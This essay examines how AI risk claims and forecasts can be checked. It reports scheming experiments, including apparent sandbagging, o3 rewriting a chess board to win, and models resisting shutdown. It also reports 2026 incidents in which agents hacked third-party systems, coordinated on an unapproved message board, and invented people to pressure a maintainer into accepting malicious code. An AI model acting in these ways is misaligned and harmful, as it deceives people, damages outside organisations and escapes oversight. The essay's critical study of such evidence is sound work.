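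In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herbert Terrace hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. He recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumbled series of demands for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

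Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on striking anecdotes in AI research, citing the TaskRabbit story as an example. They also found experiments that lacked a proper comparison. In one, researchers told models to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrongly, and they did. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities from testers, but a model that was following instructions would also give wrong answers. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although the model might simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues did accept the study's finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games.

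The critics add that a sinister story can make an ordinary result alarming. If researchers tell a model to finish its work at all costs and then to shut down, it may sometimes keep working, and people call this resisting shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and that another is better might behave just as inconsistently, but nobody would be afraid of it. The critics also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which imply beliefs and desires that the experiments have not established.

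Researchers behind some of the criticised work agreed that anyone estimating how often a model misbehaves needs proper controls, but argued that a single example is enough for some purposes. If a company says its model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail disproves the claim, however artificial the scenario. They also defended describing models in terms of beliefs, because deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you do not. They thought the paper's comparison of a model to an actor supports such language, because although an actor may not share a villain's wishes, users deal with the character the model plays.

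The reply about single examples is correct, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because a forecast that AI will escape control depends on how often models behave this way and under what conditions. One example cannot show either. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stronger evidence because they took the danger seriously. They did not claim that scheming was impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

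### What the incidents of 2026 confirmed

A year after the paper appeared, models misbehaved in ways no researcher had planned. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the models had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Outsiders could corroborate the attack itself because Hugging Face was the victim. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also found that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unapproved shared message board.

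A week later, AISI had an incident of its own during a security exercise run with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI wrote that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and that such deception had until recently been "largely theoretical".

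That answers part of the criticism AISI's own researchers had made, because the deception was unscripted and its target was a real person. It is still weak evidence of how often such deception happens. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, and AISI tested it in 43, but the runs were not independent because later agents found and used material that earlier ones had left behind. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to think it had no permitted way to succeed. AISI published some of the prompts, which allowed the security expert Bruce Schneier to read them. He said the agent went beyond its assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions", according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

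Anthropic's disclosures show how much a first account can change. On 30 July Anthropic reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems. A fourth case, from January, was found in August while staff were gathering records for METR. The company first thought the models had attacked real targets because they had been told they were in a simulation and believed it. In September it withdrew that explanation for the most serious case and wrote that it should not have relied on what the model said it believed.

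Anthropic's researchers reached the new view by replaying the Mythos 5 run with the evidence changed. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic also published the original transcript, so others can check the company's interpretation.

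Some observers blame the people running the tests. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* describes an investigation by the publication Effort, which found that the contractor Irregular had left internet connections open and told the models there were none. Effort concluded that the companies, not autonomous AI, had caused the breaches. The open connections explain how Anthropic's models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite the signs that the systems were real. In AISI's case, the internet access was deliberate.

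The incidents therefore confirm that models can attack real organisations without being told to and sometimes ignore warning signs in pursuit of a task, but not that a model has wanted power or tried to take over. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of its four cases. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

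Recursive self-improvement has produced no comparable victims or public records, so outsiders rely mostly on executives' statements. In October 2026 Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. On 29 November The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

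Both statements may be true. Suppose a company's models improve by 10 points a quarter on an internal scale. If AI's share of that gain rises from 1 point to 4 while other sources contribute less, AI has become a major factor but the overall rate of progress has not changed. Alternatively, the laboratory may have changed its mind, or its rate of progress may have risen in November. Outsiders would need the internal scores and a record of what caused each gain to tell which explanation is correct.

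### What makes a claim checkable

A checkable claim includes a threshold set in advance. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. AISI said its Astra results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached that level. OpenAI's definition is far more precise than Coxon's "hack anything", but people can still disagree about which targets count as hardened. An even more precise claim would be that, with safeguards off and a budget of $500 per attempt, a model can take control of at least 8 in 10 simulated company networks that an outside tester has chosen and kept secret.

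A claim about what a model can do should state the test's budget and safeguards so that another tester can repeat it. The tester also needs the same version of the model, which may become unavailable when the company updates it. Repeating a test guards against faults in a single attempt. When AISI repeats the Zero Energy exercise with the setup error corrected, a similar success rate would show that the extra access had made little difference.

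A machine-checked proof removes most of these difficulties for mathematical results. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies each step. Anyone can run the program without seeing the AI model or trusting the company. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem reported in the headline, and the proof doesn't show how much human help the AI had. No such method can yet establish that a model will behave safely, because nobody has a formal statement of safe behaviour to prove.

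### What the new rules let outsiders see

Several new rules require or ask AI companies to disclose more. Much of the information will go to officials and auditors, not to the public.

| Rule | Timing | What it provides | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The public sees the frameworks; state officials receive the reports |
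| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the frameworks; state officials receive the reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Auditors examine the companies |
| EU AI Act | Commission powers since August 2026 | Official evaluations of general-purpose models; fines and limits on sale | European Commission staff |
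| White House accord | Signed September 2026; auditors due by 31 December | Outside auditors and internal safety teams, by voluntary agreement | Auditors, on terms still under discussion |

Readers can use a company's safety framework to see what it has promised to test and notice when it breaks a promise, but the framework doesn't give them access to the model or the test results. Incident reports are closer to the evidence, but a company can report only what it has noticed. Anthropic's January incident went undetected until August, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have revealed it sooner. At OpenAI, the delay came after the company had seen warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) appeared more than a month after the first disclosure, and whether such early signs count as reportable incidents will depend on how officials interpret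 the rules.

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table because it can evaluate models itself. Whether those powers cover unreleased models is disputed. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the kind of internal testing in which the summer's incidents happened.

How well outsiders can check companies' claims under the White House accord depends largely on who the auditors are. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders examine and publish. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as the first of the outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should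 evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it, a standard Accenture does not meet.

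## How past forecasts turned out and what false alarms cost

Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed, whereas checking what a model can do may require access to it. Many predictions about AI expected advances far too soon, and others badly underestimated its progress. Nearly all the checkable predictions are about what AI will be able to do rather than the harm it will cause.

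### From Minsky to Hinton

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, may never have made his most notorious prediction. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot in California, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, gives good reasons to doubt the article. It gets the mathematician Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and one of the robot's makers said the reporter had described things he never saw.

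Minsky's own writing was still too optimistic. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I.J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what researchers believed, because people like to repeat the ones that failed spectacularly. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42 percent correctly thought it would take more than 50 years.

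In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ them. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Software did become good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans to take and discuss the results with other doctors. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

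### Code, jobs and *AI 2027*

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. Neither happened on time across the software industry. But by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, so his forecast was more accurate about the direction than the timing. As in radiology, automating much of the task did not replace the worker, because people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes.

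In May 2025 Amodei also said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period ends in 2030, and the word "could" will make the forecast hard to score even then. An expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast more narrowly that hiring of junior staff at technology companies would stay near its current low.

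*AI 2027*, the scenario that Vice President Vance read, is easier to score because it makes many numerical predictions for specific dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published it in April 2025 and have graded it themselves. The first four rows of the table come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and the last row comes from a later update by the same group.

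| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

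They estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so developments expected to take 13 months took 20. In the later update, they put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. These figures depend on how they weighted different measures. For 2025, averaging the individual predictions instead of averaging by category would have given 75 percent instead of 65. Their biggest error was about public opinion. They had predicted that AI would become more salient, but the survey they had chosen to track did not show that rise.

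Forecasting revenue and coding test results well is some evidence that the authors understand the industry. It is much weaker evidence that they are right about AI escaping human control, because the date they forecast for that has not yet arrived.

Newspapers have misreported how the forecasts behind *AI 2027* changed. When the scenario was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029 and less than 10 percent to each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, the year in which the chances add up to half. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that The Guardian and others compared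 the old most likely year with newer medians, which made the delay look longer than it was.

Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, then back to the end of 2030 in January 2026. On both of the later dates he thought the event was about five years away, so by his estimate three years of progress had brought it no closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a similar doubt about surveys of researchers, whose median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047. That shift could reflect real progress or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

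Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, but a date that always moves later deserves less trust. Kokotajlo's has not always moved later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group has since made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so nobody will be able to score them if governments slow AI development.

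Other scorecards are mixed too. The State of AI Report (2026) graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48 percent hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay forecasting human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, four were open or too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong.

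Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true and expressed a wish that the company had also predicted some intermediate steps.

### The 2022 tournament

The most systematic record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments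 that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after months of argument. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

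| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts may have been more accurate partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. That tendency made them less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

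Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the rule either. Extending the trend can therefore predict next year's test scores reasonably well, although it doesn't help with events that have never happened.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk. The results therefore do not favour either people who were worried about that risk or people who were not, though they do count against anyone who was unworried because they expected AI to improve slowly.

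### What experts expect now

The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. This happened little more than a year into the 15 years the forecast covered, though a 60 percent forecast is not wrong when the event happens.

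The panel also underestimated progress on software tasks. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most of the forecasts it checked were close. Forecasters underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test by 20 points but overestimated those on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81 percent.

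The panel's median date for human-level AI at office work was still 2050. Panellists gave that date on the assumption that most of them will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, so it is a forecast of the panel's opinion as well as of AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* found that the institute had confused the two when it reported answers to an earlier question, and the institute revised its report.

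The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports expert forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly and matches the best humans at nearly everything.

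Those answers show how a mistake about the speed of AI progress affects an estimate of its danger. Someone who accepts both figures and sees a 30 percent chance of rapid progress and a 70 percent chance of slow progress would put the overall danger at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 percent. If the results in mathematics persuade her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60 percent, her estimate rises substantially, to 6.8 percent, but it still depends mostly on the 2 and 10 percent figures, which nobody has been able to test.

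### Why a quiet decade proves so little

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1 percent. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, which both look excellent. If humanity goes extinct, their scores would be 0.81 and 0.98, but no one would be alive to calculate them.

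The score also does little to discourage exaggeration. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent but says 10 percent worsens her expected score by (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. If she believed a candidate had a 70 percent chance of winning an election but said 80 percent, she would lose slightly more, 0.01.

The quiet decade is weak evidence for the calmer forecaster. It had a 99 percent chance of happening if the calmer forecaster was right and a 90 percent chance if the worried one was, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the calmer forecaster by 99/90, or 1.1. At that rate, a reader who began by thinking both equally likely to be right would need 25 quiet decades to reach odds of 10 to 1.

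The record of failed predictions also misleads survivors. If 1,000 civilisations each face a 10 percent risk of extinction per decade, about 590 remain after 50 years, and in every one of them all past predictions of extinction have failed. If another 1,000 each face a 1 percent risk, about 951 remain, with the same record. Survivors therefore can't tell from the number of failed predictions which kind of civilisation they live in, though having survived is slight evidence that it is one of the safer ones.

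Forecasters can partly get around this by predicting events that would happen sooner, within people's lifetimes. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. If it does happen, the experts see an even chance that it happens by 2035, which implies an overall chance of roughly 31 percent by that year.

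Some indicators will be available much sooner. The experts expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. But reported losses could also rise because more victims come forward.

The wording of such questions can also affect whether a forecast counts as correct. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

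Indicators also settle only a little of the disagreement. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, split between a worried group who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and sceptics who put it at 0.12 percent. They looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds most. One of the best was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40 percent, so much of their dispute was about how soon the harm would come.

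### Famine, nuclear war and the year 2000 bug

Sceptics often point to older fears of catastrophe. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor traces these fears from the one after the First World War, that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution to AI. He thinks they follow a pattern in which intellectuals argue soundly that a disaster is possible, popularisers turn this into a claim that it will happen soon, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. He accepts that each prediction still needs judging on its merits, and the cases he lists ended in different ways.

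In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines in that decade killed millions. He can't claim that his warning prevented the other deaths he predicted, because he had said that nothing could, and farmers in India were already planting new wheat varieties that raised their harvests.

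Warnings about pollution were different because governments acted on them. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed apocalypses and credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving it. Yet he also writes that most wealthy countries made companies install the equipment that cleaned the air and water. The predictions of a poisoned planet were exaggerated, but they also failed partly because the warnings helped bring about the laws requiring this equipment.

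It is still unclear whether forecasts of nuclear war were false alarms. Treaties and caution may have prevented a war, the danger may have been small, or people may have been lucky. If the risk had been 1 percent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of getting to 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 46 percent. The absence of one so far is therefore unsurprising even on a fairly alarming estimate of the risk.

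The year 2000 bug is the hardest case to classify. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Critics noted that countries that spent much less also had few problems. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had fixed. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Both sides could be right if the most important repairs were necessary and much of the other spending was not.

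To tell a false warning from one that helped prevent harm, a historian can look at places where nobody acted. Critics of the year 2000 repairs did this. Few such comparisons are possible for AI, because if one country restricted advanced AI and another did not, a disaster in the second could also kill everyone in the first.

### Whether false alarms stop people listening

Acting on a false alarm can do great harm, which people overlook when they argue that a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless worry. In 1976 the Indian government, which feared overpopulation, sterilised more than six million men, many under pressure or by force. An exaggerated forecast about AI could likewise lead to emergency powers that remain in place after the fear has passed.

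False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three in four of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 percent more people, other things being equal. This is consistent with false alarms making people ignore warnings, although the study did not observe whether individuals had done so.

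Studies that asked people directly have found a smaller effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. The share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people there took protective action, and most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that when two hurricanes threatened the Carolina coast in 1996, the false alarm for the first had little influence on whether residents left for the second. In a laboratory game about salting icy roads, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that very high false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but that slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Although false alarms can erode trust, a few probably don't destroy it.

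This evidence applies only partly to AI. A tornado warning covers a small area for less than an hour. People there are told to take shelter, which is little trouble, and by evening they know whether the tornado came. A warning about AI may cover decades, and most people who hear it can respond only by worrying or voting.

Weather warnings also come from one official service with its own record, whereas AI forecasts come from many unconnected people whose records the public may confuse. If 2030 passes without disaster, someone who remembers Coxon's post may dismiss a warning from a different researcher who never gave a date. That warning could be about AI-driven attacks on hospitals or power grids, for which there is already much better evidence than for extinction.

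## How to state uncertainty about AI risk

Researchers who warn about AI can make clear exactly what their own forecasts claim, though they can't undo other people's failed ones. Axios described the main difficulty during the September panic. People inside an AI lab may use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but to outsiders it sounds as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

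The public can reasonably find this alarming. Someone who sincerely sees a 10 percent chance that everyone will die should take it as seriously as a 10 percent chance calculated from crash records. But new evidence could change the first estimate much more than the second. Suppose an engineer has recorded 100 crashes in 1,000 flights. One more safe flight lowers her estimate from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. An AI researcher with no such record might move from 10 percent to 3 or 30 after reading one good paper. This gives listeners an extra reason to pay for research, because it could quickly change the estimate.

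Researchers will probably keep giving such percentages, though whether anyone should is disputed. Experiments on other subjects offer some guidance on how to state them.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Speakers often leave out uncertainty because they worry about looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether that worry is justified.

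In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the single figure and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

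| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the verbal statement clearly reduced trust. When van der Bles and colleagues combined four of the experiments, a range also slightly reduced trust in the number, about a quarter as much as a verbal statement did, but made almost no difference to trust in the source. Neither kind of statement increased trust.

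Small changes in format mattered. In another experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not significantly reduce trust in the figure, although the range was very wide. Giving only the range reduced trust by about half a point. The word "estimated" did not cause such a drop, but readers didn't notice that it meant the number was uncertain. A journalist who writes "an estimated 10 percent" therefore probably tells readers little about the uncertainty.

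The last experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. The site randomly showed visitors one of three versions of a story about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than did readers who saw "3.9%" alone, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

These results apply only partly to AI. The experiments concerned facts about the present, and the researchers acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to deal with. Official statisticians also have a method for calculating their ranges, whereas the only range available for extinction is a spread of opinions, such as the one from the sceptics' 0.1 percent to the worried group's 25 percent in Lohn's example. A reader who sees that range may reasonably conclude that nobody knows. The reader should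 then trust the figure less, even if they trust the person who honestly reported it as much as before.

### Words that readers hear differently

Some speakers avoid numbers and say that a catastrophe is "unlikely" or that the risk is "meaningful". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to make such words precise by assigning them probabilities. In its reports, "very likely" means at least 90 percent.

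Most readers don't interpret "very likely" as the IPCC intends. Fordham University describes a study led by its psychologist David Budescu, in which more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries interpreted eight sentences from IPCC reports. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent. Printing the numbers beside the words helped in every country, but most people still misread the terms. The share who read them as intended rose from 27 to 40 percent, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

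Definitions in an appendix help even less. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), reports that giving people a conversion table only slightly improved their answers. Organisations also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that "likely" means 66 to 100 percent for the IPCC but 60 to 90 percent for NATO. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) explains that "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent for US intelligence analysts, so an analyst could call Hubinger's 10 percent "very unlikely" without disagreeing with him.

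Readers tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones when these are expressed in words. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are low, so putting them into words may make them sound higher. An official who calls extinction "very unlikely", meaning 1 percent, may leave an audience thinking of a much larger figure. The official would then have amplified the perceived danger while trying to play it down, even if quoted accurately.

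### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to change what people do. Psychologists who study such messages think people judge both how serious the threat is and whether they can do anything about it. People who see a serious threat and no useful response tend to try to reduce their fear instead of the danger, for example by not thinking about the danger.

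In a classic 1960s study, the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and instructions for planning a visit. About 28 percent of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3 percent of those who received only the warning and a general recommendation. The more frightening booklet did not lead to more vaccinations. Later reviews of many such studies have consistently found that fear appeals work better when they describe an effective response, though they often have some effect without one.

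Coxon's thread gave most of its audience no such response. After it spread, an arts reporter asked her friend Emily Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon had no answer. He named no project to shut down and no executive who should resign, and he published no documents showing what the companies had done wrong. She therefore thought he was more likely to create anxiety than change.

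Her criticism is mostly fair, although Coxon did raise the idea of a temporary ban. He appealed mainly to researchers at AI companies, who could act on it, and several spoke out. Almost none of the other people who saw the thread were among those he was asking to act.

Forlini asks for two different things, evidence and a way to respond. Internal emails might have made Coxon's accusations more convincing, but they would not have shown the arts reporter what to do. Coxon could also have asked readers to support a particular bill without publishing any emails.

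People can protect themselves from tetanus by getting a jab, but nobody can protect only themselves from extinction, and one letter to a legislator will rarely change a law. A speaker can honestly say that such letters matter when many people send them, but that will probably motivate fewer people than a map to the health centre does.

Frightening texts may also reduce confidence in a remedy. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and answered questions before and after. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. If the loss of confidence in testing is typical, campaigners for compulsory safety tests should explain what the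 tests can achieve as well as what might go wrong without them.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems in human terms, such as saying that they "think", and others avoided this. The wording made little or no difference to what people believed. Hou and colleagues tested only a single reading, so years of such language could still have an effect. But speakers who want to avoid misleading people should probably worry more about whether their claims are accurate than about whether they describe AI in human terms.

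### Which messages move people

The Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand stronger AI policy, ran the most detailed test of which AI risks prompt people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

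In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

The test of British adults mentioned earlier also ranked extinction last. But the American method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people each one persuades. Extinction could come last and still persuade many people. People also reported what would make them act, which doesn't show that they would. Three messages can't represent everything someone might say about a theme, and one poor message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

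Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI. Their results cast some doubt on the first explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle even though they presumably remind people of death too. The third explanation fits the results better, since most people have a job or know a child.

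The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in the foundation's focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely saw it as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Like Coxon's readers, they had no public response in mind for the danger they saw.

During the alarm of September 2026, a warning about extinction reached a larger audience than any earlier AI warning. This doesn't contradict these results, because the test measured what would make people act, not what they would look at. Trippenbach and colleagues had expected bold statements about extinction to catch people's attention before most people dismissed them.

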